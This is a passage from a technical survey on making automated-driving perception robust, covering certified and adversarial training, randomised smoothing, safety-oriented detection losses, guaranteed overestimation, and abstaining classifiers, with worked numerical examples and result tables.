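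Interval bounds can also help when nobody needs a proof. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) added them to single-step adversarial training, which is prone to catastrophic overfitting. A loss that multiplies powers of the adversarial and IBP losses, $L_{\text{adv}}^{1-\alpha}L_{\text{IBP}}^{\alpha}$, prevented this overfitting in standard set-ups when they tuned it for that purpose. At large radii on CIFAR-10, pure IBP training resisted attacks better than ten-step PGD training, although this depended on shallower networks and longer training.

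### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. It is more accurate than a certified network, but a verifier can prove almost nothing about it.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which compares the features of the teacher and student networks, the values just before the last layer. CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss based on the squared distance between the teacher's features on the clean image and a range for the student's features. The lower end of the range mixes the student's features on the attacked image with the lower interval bounds, and the upper end mixes the same features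 with the upper bounds. The penalty uses whichever end is farther from the teacher's features. The table gives averages over six training runs.

| Dataset | ε | CC-IBP, clean / certified | CC-Dist, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.8% / 63.5% | 81.6% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.1% / 34.9% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.3% / 26.5% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| ImageNet, 64×64 pixels | 1/255 | 26.4% / 13.6% | 28.6% / 14.1% |

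Both measures improve everywhere, though the certified gain at 8/255 is well within the uncertainty of the runs.

AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduce in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares only the class probabilities:

$$(1-\alpha)\,D\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

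The student must give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. This replaces the hard label in adversarial training with a softer target. If the teacher assigns 0.8 to "pedestrian" and 0.2 to "no pedestrian", the student's loss is lowest when its logit for "pedestrian" is higher by log 4, or about 1.4. With a hard label, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the gap up. In a test without the IBP term, imitating the teacher only on clean images lowered accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by 41 to 42 points.

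The next table compares AD-CERT with the other methods. It gives clean accuracy first, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. All the networks have seven layers and use ReLU, except SortNet, which has a special architecture.

| Dataset, ε | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 / 98.3 | 99.1 / 98.4 | 99.2 / 98.4 | – | 99.3 / 98.5 | 99.0 / 98.1 |
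| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 98.7 / 93.7 | 98.7 / 93.9 | – | 98.9 / 94.0 | 98.5 / 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 67.7 / 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 54.8 / 40.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 43.8 / 27.9 | 40.1 / 28.2 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

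On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than CC-Dist's, but its clean accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. Many designers would prefer CC-Dist for its higher clean accuracy.

Melis and colleagues also trained both methods with the same teacher and software, and AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points (65.2% against 59.8%). Its lead was 4.1 points on TinyImageNet (27.7% against 23.6%) and 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (35.6% against 34.6%). CC-Dist still had higher clean accuracy each time, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Tuning probably explains much of the two larger gaps, because De Palma's own CC-Dist networks reached 64.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 27.6% on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the difference.

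The students remain well behind their teachers on clean images, but their robustness is provable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's teacher had 88.7% clean accuracy and 72.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 79.2% and 68.4% for the student. At 8/255, the clean gap was 20 points. With 1,000 seconds per image, a verifier could not prove robustness on any of the first ten images for any of the teachers, and De Palma's CIFAR-10 teachers reached at most 1.2% certified accuracy on 500 images.

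### Lipschitz-bounded networks

SortNet, from 2022, builds the guarantee into its architecture. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, which here means that if every pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$, each class score also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The predicted class therefore cannot change if its score leads the next by more than $2\varepsilon$. A lead of 0.05 is enough for $\varepsilon = 2/255$, where $2\varepsilon$ is about 0.016, but not for $\varepsilon = 8/255$, where it is about 0.063. Checking the lead takes a single run of the network, with no separate verifier.

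SortNet reaches 40.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.5 points above the best ReLU network in the table, with similar clean accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius. At smaller radii ReLU networks do better, and on TinyImageNet SortNet trails AD-CERT by ten points in certified accuracy and 14 in clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues note that architectures like SortNet are non-smooth and have sparse gradients, which may make them harder to train.

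### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the network as it is and changes how the system uses it. The system adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the commonest answer. If the network gives that answer with probability $p$ above one half, the answer cannot change for any perturbation whose Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) is below

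$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. More noise increases the first factor but makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers $p$ and clean accuracy. Suppose $p$ is 0.90 at $\sigma=0.25$, 0.80 at 0.5 and 0.60 at 1.0. The radius is then 0.32, 0.42 and 0.25, so the middle setting protects this image best.

The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can compute $p$ exactly. The system estimates a lower limit on $p$ from a finite sample, and there is a small chance, often set at 0.1%, that the limit is too high and the certificate is invalid. Sampling also takes time, since with 1,000 noisy copies per image and ten images a second, the car would have to run its network 10,000 times a second.

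The method needs only the network's answers, so it works with networks of any size. De Palma notes that smoothing is most effective when perturbations are measured by Euclidean length. This is a weakness for cameras, because a perturbation can touch every pixel. Spread evenly over the 360,960 pixels of a SMIRK image, a Euclidean radius of 0.42 allows a change of less than a fifth of one brightness step per pixel. Covering a change of 2/255 on every pixel would take a radius of 4.7.

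### How far this is from a car's camera

Certified networks usually have seven layers and take images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. SMIRK's camera image has 88 times as many pixels, even though SMIRK is only a small demonstrator. Certified networks also give one label per image, whereas a detector outputs many boxes.

Bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and proofs take a long time. Melis and colleagues needed about three days on part of one data-centre graphics card to certify their CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 on the test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are bigger obstacles than the number of parameters. Gowal and colleagues trained a network of 17 million parameters with IBP in 2018, and interval bounds add only modest, predictable overhead.

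Accuracy is even further behind. With ten classes, the best certified accuracy at 8/255 is about 40%, while the strongest adversarially trained networks have 75% accuracy under attack. On 64-pixel ImageNet, the best figures are 28.6% clean and 14.1% certified, though that task has 1,000 classes and is harder than telling pedestrians from background.

A designer could simplify the task to suit the method by having a small certified network classify only a 64-pixel crop around each object the radar detects. SMIRK's radar indicates where the object is, and a pedestrian 80 metres away is only about 20 pixels tall. The designer would have to shrink images of nearer pedestrians to fit the crop. Averaging neighbouring pixels to do this would preserve the guarantee, because an average of changes no larger than $\varepsilon$ is itself no larger than $\varepsilon$. The proof would cover only the crop's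 label, not the choice of crop, the distance, or any object the radar missed.

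## Training a model to err on the safe side or to abstain

Standard adversarial and certified training penalise every wrong answer in the perturbation set. A designer who would accept an oversized box, an underestimated distance, or no answer can write this tolerance into the loss, which makes the task easier for the model. Most such losses deal only with ordinary errors on unmodified inputs, but a few also cover perturbations.

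### Boxes that cover the object

The usual measure of a predicted box is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box $P$ and the true box $G$ share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the object is a square with sides of 1. A square box with sides of 1.25 that encloses the object has an IoU of 1/1.5625, or 0.64, and so does a square box with sides of 0.8 inside it. But the smaller box leaves 36% of the object uncovered, and a motion planner may treat that part as free space.

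Liao and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 to measure coverage by intersection over ground truth (IoGT):

$$\mathrm{IoGT}(P,G)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(P\cap G)}{\mathrm{area}(G)}$$

The large box scores 1 and the small one 0.64. Their safety requirement, which they later named USC (uncompromising spatial constraints), demands full coverage and also forbids placing the box farther away than the object. The 2026 paper by Liao and colleagues turns the requirement into a score by multiplying the IoGT in the camera view by a distance ratio:

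$$\mathrm{USC}=\mathrm{IoGT}\times\Big(\prod_{i}\min\big(1,\;d_G^{\,i}/d_P^{\,i}\big)\Big)^{1/3}$$

Here $i$ runs over three points of each box seen from above: the corner nearest the car and the outermost visible corners on the left and right. Their distances from the car are $d_G^{\,i}$ in the true box and $d_P^{\,i}$ in the predicted box. If all three points are 20 metres away and the model puts them at 22 metres, the ratio is 0.91. If the predicted box also covers only 90% of the object, the score is 0.82.

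The formula in the 2026 paper has "max" where this one has "min". That must be a misprint, because the 2022 formula has "min" and, according to the 2026 paper's text, the ratio saturates at 1 when none of the three points is too far away. With "max", the box at 22 metres would get a perfect ratio of 1, and a box at 18 metres would get 1.11.

IoGT can't train a detector by itself. Once a box covers the object, enlarging or shrinking it slightly makes no difference to the score, and a box that misses the object entirely scores 0 wherever it is. In both cases the gradient is zero. The 2022 loss therefore keeps an ordinary accuracy loss $L_{\text{acc}}$:

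$$\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{IoGT})+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{acc}}$$

With $\lambda=0.2$ and $1-\mathrm{IoU}$ as the accuracy loss, the large box in the example has a loss of 0.29 and the small one 0.36. For training, Liao and colleagues compute IoGT from the volumes of the three-dimensional boxes. This version is stricter than their requirement because it also rewards covering the back of the object, which is hidden from the car.

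They tested $\lambda=0.2$ on FCOS3D, a detector that estimates three-dimensional boxes from a single camera. They trained it from scratch for 20 epochs on a small part of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Accuracy rose more slowly and fluctuated slightly more than with the standard loss, but it reached a similar level in the later epochs, and the safety score was much higher. Fine-tuning on simulated parking scenes with pedestrians gave a similar result. Both experiments were small and used only one value of $\lambda$, so they do not show how accuracy changes as $\lambda$ rises.

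### An overlap score that favours the near side

A USC score can't distinguish a tight safe box from a loose one, since both score 1. The ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU) avoids this by giving more weight to the parts of the object that are nearer the car. A point at distance $\rho$ has weight $(\rho_G/\rho)^\alpha$, where $\rho_G$ is the distance of the object's centre, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the near side counts. Writing $W$ for the weighted area:

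$$\text{EC-IoU}(P,G)=\frac{W(P\cap G)}{W(G)+\mathrm{area}(P)-\mathrm{area}(P\cap G)}$$

In one example, a narrow truck occupies the road from 8 to 12 metres ahead. One predicted box runs from 7 to 11 metres and another from 9 to 13 metres. Both overlap the truck by 3 metres and have an IoU of 0.6.

| Score | Box 1 m too near | Box 1 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| EC-IoU, $\alpha=2$ | 0.66 | 0.54 |
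| EC-IoU, $\alpha=4$ | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Only a box that matches the true one exactly scores 1, so the loss $1-\text{EC-IoU}$ still rewards accuracy. But when the network is unsure of the distance, the loss favours guessing slightly too near. Computing the score takes hardly longer than computing IoU, because Liao and colleagues approximate each weighted area by multiplying the unweighted area by an average of the weights at its corners.

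### From better boxes to fewer collisions

A safety score is useful only if it is related to accidents. In a driving simulator, Liao's team compared the scores of several detectors with the collision rates of cars that used them. The absolute correlation was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS (the standard nuScenes score), and 0.925 for NDS-USC (the mean of NDS and the average USC score). NDS-USC was therefore the best of the three at predicting which detectors led to fewer collisions, but a correlation across existing detectors does not prove that training for the score prevents collisions.

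The choice of score can change how much better one system looks than another. A test at a road intersection in Germany compared a car's own lidar with a system that also used roadside lidar. With ordinary IoU as the criterion for a correct box, the roadside data raised mAP from 57.0% to 67.5%. With EC-IoU as the criterion, it raised mAP only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

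Fine-tuning with EC-IoU slightly improved both safety and accuracy. The team trained two camera-based detectors for 12 epochs, then for six more with the new loss. On PETR, NDS-USC rose from 64.1% to 64.8% and NDS from 52.1% to 52.5%. On PGD (the detector, not the attack of the same name), NDS-USC rose from 64.2% to 65.4% and mAP from 46.9% to 47.6%. These figures are averages of three runs.

The most direct evidence comes from SparseDrive, a network that learns detection and path planning together. The researchers added the EC-IoU loss to SparseDrive's detection loss, changed nothing else, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

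| Detection loss | Collision rate | NDS | Distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.111% | 52.4% | 0.59 m |
| With EC-IoU, $\alpha=2$ | 0.086% | 51.7% | 0.60 m |
| With EC-IoU, $\alpha=4$ | 0.078% | 51.5% | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by nearly 30%, while NDS fell by one point. Both collision rates are low, and they come from recorded drives, in which other road users cannot react to the planned path. None of these experiments perturbed the input, so they don't measure how the detectors behave under attack.

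### Distances and the pinball loss

For a single number such as a distance, the simplest asymmetric loss is the pinball loss. With true distance $y$ and estimate $\hat y$, it is

$$L_\tau(y,\hat y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } \hat y\le y\\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } \hat y> y\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.05$, judging an obstacle 2 metres too far away costs 1.9, and judging it 2 metres too near costs 0.1.

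Suppose the model raises $\hat y$ by one centimetre. The loss rises by 0.95 units in the cases where the obstacle is nearer than $\hat y$, and falls by 0.05 units in the others. These changes balance when the obstacle is nearer in 5% of cases, so the average loss is lowest when $\hat y$ is the 5% quantile of the true distance, given the image. Setting $\tau=0.5$ penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, which gives the median.

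The safety margin therefore adapts to the image. If a clear image leaves a normal distribution centred on 20 metres with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, the best estimate is 17.5 metres. If fog raises the standard deviation to 4 metres, the best estimate falls to 13.4 metres. Subtracting a fixed 2.5 metres from every estimate would give the same result in clear weather but would be unsafe in fog.

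A smaller $\tau$ makes unsafe errors rarer but is harder to learn. At $\tau=0.001$, only about ten of 10,000 training images should have an obstacle nearer than the estimate, so the result depends heavily on those few. The 5% rate is also an average over data like the training set, and the actual rate may be higher in some kinds of scene and lower in others. This is one reason to check the margin again on new data, for example with the conformal methods that enlarge boxes after training.

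The pinball loss does not protect against perturbations. If the model estimates 17.5 metres for an obstacle at 20 metres, an attack that raises the estimate by 3 metres, to 20.5 metres, makes it unsafe.

### Estimates that provably never fall short

The pinball loss makes unsafe errors rare, but in some applications even rare ones are unacceptable. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, train a network $g$ that provably never falls below the function $f$ it approximates. Their examples include braking distance, where overestimating is the safe error. The same method works for underestimates.

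It requires $f$ to be non-decreasing, which means that raising an input never lowers the output. Braking distance as a function of speed has this property. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input range into cells, each with a lowest corner $a$ and a highest corner $a'$.
2. Compute $f(a')$, the largest value $f$ can take in the cell.
3. Train a non-decreasing network $g$ so that $g(a)\ge f(a')$ in every cell.
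4. Check this condition at every lowest corner. If it fails anywhere, train again with a larger network.

The proof is then one line. For any input $x$ in a cell,

$$g(x)\;\ge\; g(a)\;\ge\; f(a')\;\ge\; f(x)$$

Checking a finite number of corners therefore proves the property for the whole input range.

Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s², so its braking distance is $v^2/14$. For a cell from 10 to 12 m/s, the network must output at least 10.3 metres at 10 m/s, although the true distance is 7.1 metres. Splitting the cell in half lowers the requirement at 10 m/s to 8.6 metres. Smaller cells make the estimate more accurate, but their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An adaptive version of the method uses small cells only where $f$ changes quickly.

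Gauffriau and colleagues keep the network non-decreasing by allowing only non-negative weights and using a smooth, S-shaped activation function. Their training loss penalises values below the target more than values above it.

They tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs and 150,000 precomputed values. The error in the table is the root mean square error.

| Training | Error | Test points overestimated | Proof |
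|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | no |
| Ordinary, with 300 added to every target | 302.6 | 100% | no |
| Guaranteed overestimation | 309.3 | 100% | yes |

The guarantee raised the error about 94-fold, though Gauffriau and colleagues consider the result acceptable for the application. Adding a constant 300 raised the error almost as much and provided no proof. Most of the error comes from the width of the cells. On average, the target at a cell's highest corner was 263 above the true value at its lowest corner. Halving the width of the cells in all six dimensions would reduce this gap but require 64 times as many cells.

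The method can't take a camera image as input. An image has far too many pixels, and a brighter pixel does not consistently mean that an obstacle is nearer or farther. The method suits functions that come after perception and have only a few inputs, such as the braking distance at a given speed and road gradient. Input errors are also easy to handle there. If the measured speed may be off by 1 m/s, the system can add 1 m/s before feeding it to the network, and because the network is non-decreasing, the result is still an overestimate.

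### Bounds that stay valid when errors add up

The distance estimate that reaches the brake controller often contains several errors, such as those from the camera, the calibration and the car's own position. Adding the safe margins for each error does not necessarily give a safe margin for the total at the same risk. Aviation engineers address this with overbounding, in which they replace each error's distribution with a normal distribution that has at least as much probability in the tails. The sum of independent normal errors is also normal, so they can compute a limit for the total directly.

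Suppose two independent errors each have a normal overbound with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. Their total then exceeds 4.4 metres in a given direction with a probability of at most 0.1%. Someone who knew only a separate limit for each error would have to allow each one half of the risk and add the two limits, which gives 6.6 metres. The 4.4-metre limit depends on independence, but fog can increase several errors at once, and the 6.6-metre limit holds even in that case.

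Classical overbounds use one distribution for all conditions. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to output the mean and standard deviation of the overbound for the current conditions. The loss has three main parts. Pinball losses at many values of $\tau$ estimate the quantiles of the error. A constraint makes the normal overbound at least as cautious as the estimated quantiles, apart from a slack of 0.25%. A penalty on the gap between the overbound and the quantiles keeps the overbound from being wider than necessary.

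They tested it on errors in satellite navigation, not on camera or lidar data. For signals that had bounced off buildings, the gap between the lower and upper 0.1% limits was 83% narrower than with a standard two-step overbound. Much of this gain came from varying the bound with conditions such as the satellite's elevation and the signal strength, whereas the standard method used the same bound for all conditions. On an artificial error distribution with no such conditions, the gap was only 7% narrower.

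The guarantee is also limited to the estimated quantiles at a finite set of levels. Extending it to the levels in between requires further assumptions about the distribution. Liu and colleagues usually used 100 evenly spaced levels, the lowest at about 1%. A limit for a risk of 0.1% therefore depends on how well the normal distribution describes errors rarer than those the constraint covers.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

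All of these losses fix the dangerous direction in advance. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* presents a way to compute it from a simulation of the complete system. The simulation gives a risk $\rho(s,e)$ for making the perception error $e$ in state $s$, and the training loss becomes

$$L(s,\hat s)+\lambda\,\rho(s,\hat s-s)$$

where $\hat s$ is the estimated state. The risk can be the average of the simulated future costs or, for more caution, the average of only the worst outcomes.

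In the study's simplest example, a camera watches a pendulum balanced upright. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, estimating 0.4 is less risky than estimating 0, because the controller still pushes in the right direction. With ordinary training, the system kept the pendulum from tipping too far for an average of 234 time steps out of 500. With the risk term, the average was 492.

In the main experiment, a detector looks for other aircraft in camera images so that the controller can avoid them. The risk term interpolates between the risk $\rho_{\text{seen}}$ of a state in which the detector finds the aircraft and the risk $\rho_{\text{missed}}$ of one in which it does not, using the detector's confidence $p$:

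$$p\,\rho_{\text{seen}}+(1-p)\,\rho_{\text{missed}}$$

If the risks are 0.1 and 0.8, raising the confidence by 0.1 lowers this term by 0.07. If a collision is unavoidable, both risks are 1 and the term has no effect. Training therefore concentrates on states where there is just enough time to avoid a collision if the detector sees the other aircraft.

The researchers also used the risk to decide which training images to generate, with more from states where an error would matter most. They then simulated 1,000 encounters in which two aircraft would come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of each other if neither took action. Training on the risk-based images reduced these near-collisions by 33%. Adding the risk term to the loss helped only slightly on its own, and combining the two methods reduced near-collisions by 37%.

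The risk function assigned no collision risk to false alarms, so only the ordinary loss penalised them, even though needless manoeuvres also have drawbacks. The study provides no guarantee for any single image and did not include tests on perturbed images.

### Adding perturbations to a one-sided loss

An asymmetric loss can also account for perturbations if training evaluates it at the worst image in the perturbation set. In adversarial training, the attack then searches only for changes that make the obstacle seem farther away. In certified training, the loss uses only the upper bound that IBP computes.

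Suppose an obstacle is 20 metres away and IBP gives a range of 17.1 to 20.6 metres for the network's estimate. A rule that allows an error of 1 metre in either direction fails by 1.9 metres at the lower end. The range is 3.5 metres wide and the rule allows only 2, so training has to narrow the range as well as shift it. A one-sided rule that forbids only overestimates fails by 0.6 metres, and the network can satisfy it by lowering all its estimates by that amount. This makes the estimates less accurate on ordinary images, but it avoids narrowing the ranges, which causes much of the accuracy loss in certified networks.

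*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) applies a related idea to a whole detector. Cheng starts from PIXOR, a network that finds cars in lidar scans. It divides the ground into cells of 0.4 by 0.4 metres and outputs seven numbers for each: the probability of a car, two numbers for its angle, two for its position and two for its size. Cheng keeps the main part of the trained network fixed and gives it two output branches. One covers the critical area near the car carrying the lidar, which in Cheng's experiment extends 30 metres ahead and 15 metres to each side. The other covers the rest and keeps its ordinary training.

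In the critical area, the loss for a cell that contains a car is zero if the probability is above the detection threshold and each of the other six numbers is within a set tolerance of its label. The loss for an empty cell is zero if the probability is below the threshold. To add perturbations, Cheng lets each value at a late layer of the network vary by up to $\xi$ and computes the resulting output ranges with interval bounds. The loss then uses the lowest probability for a cell with a car, the highest probability for an empty cell, and both ends of the range for each of the six numbers that describe the box.

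If this loss reaches zero for a training scan, two guarantees follow. Any scan whose values at that layer differ by at most $\xi$ also gives a detection within the tolerances. The designer can also compute a margin that makes the predicted box cover the labelled one. For a predicted car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres, take tolerances of 0.1 metres for each position coordinate, about 2% for the size and 10 degrees for the angle. The margin then has three sources:

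- A position error of up to $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}$, or 0.14 metres, can occur in any direction.
- The angle and size errors together add up to 0.18 metres at the front and back.
- The same errors add up to 0.41 metres at each side, because turning a long car moves its ends sideways.

The enlarged box measures about 5.1 by 2.9 metres. The side margin is large enough to make a car in the next lane seem to intrude, so the angle tolerance matters most.

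The steps after the network must also preserve the guarantee. Several cells usually detect the same car, and detectors normally keep only the most confident box and delete the others that overlap it, which can remove the box that the guarantee covers. Cheng instead draws one box around all the overlapping boxes. In his tests on KITTI, a public driving dataset, up to 20 boxes described a single car, and the combined box could be up to 60% wider and 30% longer. He calls this first version of the procedure non-optimal.

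There is little evidence yet on how well the training works. Cheng found that some ordinarily trained models already had a loss of zero with $\xi=0.001$ and tolerances of 0.01, so they needed no hardening against a perturbation that small. He reports no accuracy or collision figures for larger values. As with Cheng's 2019 method, the guarantee applies to changes in the network's internal values, not directly to changes in the sensor data.

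Cheng counts only missed objects as a safety problem because he is considering fully automated driving. He notes that the priority is reversed for driver assistance such as emergency braking, where the driver remains in control. The same detector could therefore need a different loss depending on whether it is used for full automation or driver assistance.

### Buying robustness with abstention

A classifier may have no harmless wrong answer but can still decline to answer. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, define two errors for such a classifier. The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of ordinary images on which it is wrong or abstains. The adversarial error $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the share for which some image in the perturbation set makes it give a wrong answer without abstaining. They minimise the sum

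$$R_{\text{nat}}+\lambda\,R_{\text{adv}}$$

Abstaining is therefore an error on an ordinary image but not on a perturbed one.

The simplest method takes a classifier that cannot abstain and makes it abstain near its decision boundary. The margin of an image is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the classifier abstains if the margin is at most a threshold $\gamma$. Give the margin a minus sign when the answer is wrong, and let $F(m)$ be the share of images whose signed margin is below $m$. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that

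$$R_{\text{nat}}=F(\gamma),\qquad R_{\text{adv}}\le F(\varepsilon-\gamma)$$

The natural error follows from the definitions, since the classifier answers correctly only if the signed margin exceeds $\gamma$. For the adversarial error, suppose an image has the right answer with margin $m$. A harmful image must have a wrong answer and a margin above $\gamma$, or the classifier would abstain. All images within $m$ of the original have the right answer, and all images within $\gamma$ of the harmful one have a wrong answer. These regions cannot overlap, so the original and harmful images are at least $m+\gamma$ apart. The attack can move the image by at most $\varepsilon$, so it can succeed only if $m\le\varepsilon-\gamma$. A similar argument covers images that the classifier gets wrong from the start.

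The table shows the result for an invented classifier at $\varepsilon=8/255$.

| Threshold $\gamma$ | Natural error | Adversarial error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 45% |
| 4/255 | 24% | 24% |
| 8/255 | 45% | 15% |
| 12/255 | 65% | 5% |

Raising the threshold makes the classifier more robust but can never lower its natural error. How much that error rises depends on how many images lie near the boundary. Here, the first increase adds nine points of natural error and removes at least 21 points of adversarial error. Laidlaw and Feizi saw the same pattern for small thresholds with an adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10.

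In practice, nobody can compute the margin of a deep network exactly, so the system has to attack every incoming image and abstain if the attack changes the answer. At ten images a second, a 20-step attack requires 200 forward and backward passes a second. If the attack misses a harmful perturbation, the system answers when it should have abstained, and the bound on the adversarial error no longer holds.

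### Training the abstain region with the classifier

Laidlaw and Feizi's own method, CARL (combined abstention robustness learning), avoids the attack at run time by giving the network an extra output for "abstain". The loss on ordinary images is the usual one, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the right class. On attacked images, one version of the loss is

$$-\log\,(p_y+p_{\text{abstain}})$$

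Suppose the network gives an attacked image of a pedestrian probabilities of 0.2 for "pedestrian", 0.7 for "abstain" and 0.1 for "no pedestrian". Ordinary adversarial training would assign a loss of 1.61, while CARL would assign 0.11. For the same probabilities on the unmodified image, CARL would also assign 1.61, so training discourages the network from abstaining on unmodified images.

The attack also has to change, because an ordinary attack may produce an image on which the network abstains, which is harmless under this definition. Laidlaw and Feizi developed six attacks that search for images the network misclassifies without abstaining. They used some in training and all six in testing.

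On MNIST and CIFAR-10, CARL had lower natural and adversarial errors than the method with a fixed threshold. The paper suggests several possible reasons. The abstain region can be wider in some places than in others. The boundary can be simpler, because it no longer has to wind between the perturbation sets of neighbouring images from different classes. The network can also learn to abstain for reasons other than closeness to a boundary, and it usually abstained on pure noise.

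The adversarial errors come from tests, so a stronger attack could find more of them. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that many earlier detectors of adversarial images failed once Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector and the classifier together. Laidlaw and Feizi's six attacks also target both. To certify such a network, a verifier would have to prove that no perturbation in the set makes a wrong class score higher than both the right class and "abstain".

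The definition also ignores attacks meant to make the system abstain. Ignoring them is reasonable if the car responds to an abstention by slowing down or relying on another sensor. In SMIRK, however, abstaining means not braking, so forcing the system to abstain on a pedestrian has the same effect as making it miss the pedestrian. For SMIRK, the caution loss should therefore count abstention on a pedestrian as an error.

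### Certificates for one class

If only one kind of error has to be impossible, a network can be built so that the proof is cheap for that kind alone. Let $g(x)$ be the score for "pedestrian", and let the classifier report a pedestrian when $g(x)$ is positive. Suppose $g$ is convex, so that its graph never drops below any of its tangents. Then for every image $x'$ in the perturbation set,

$$g(x')\;\ge\;g(x)-\varepsilon\sum_k\Big|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_k}(x)\Big|$$

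No perturbation can hide the pedestrian if the right-hand side is positive. With a score of 0.6 and derivatives whose absolute values add up to 40, this holds for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.015, or about 3.8/255. The calculation takes one run of the network and one gradient. It gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier, and for other convex functions it may underestimate the safe radius but never overestimates it.

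A network with ReLU activations is convex if all its weights after the first layer are non-negative. This constraint limits what the network can represent, so feature-convex networks apply another function to the image before the convex part. If this function can enlarge a perturbation by at most a factor $K$, the designer computes the radius from the convex part's score and derivatives and divides it by $K$.

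The certificate applies only when the score is positive. When the score is negative, the tangent still gives a lower limit, but proving that no pedestrian appears requires an upper limit, and a convex function can rise steeply away from its tangent. For SMIRK, such a network could support a claim about missed pedestrians under perturbation, but the limit of one false detection per thousand images would need separate evidence.

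## How much accuracy has to be given up

Nearly every method so far lowers clean accuracy, by a few points in the best adversarially trained networks and by tens of points in some certified ones. More data or a better procedure could recover this accuracy if the training method causes the loss, but if the task itself forces it, a designer can only choose a point on the Pareto front. Researchers have proved theorems supporting each explanation, and these are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data.

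### A task that forces the loss

The best-known argument for a forced loss comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They construct an artificial task with two equally likely labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

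A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of many is reliable. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the average has a mean of $0.03\,y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attack that may change each feature by 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from $0.03\,y$ to $-0.03\,y$. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the other label, and the sign of their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack hardly changes the strong feature, which is +1 or −1.

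Tsipras and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Let $A$ be how often the classifier predicts the strong feature's label when the weak features indicate the other label, and $B$ how often it predicts the opposite label when the strong and weak features agree. On clean inputs the weak features indicate the true label, so the error is $(1-p)A+pB$. Under attack they indicate the wrong label, so the accuracy is $pA+(1-p)B$. Since $p$ is at least 1/2, the accuracy under attack is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error.

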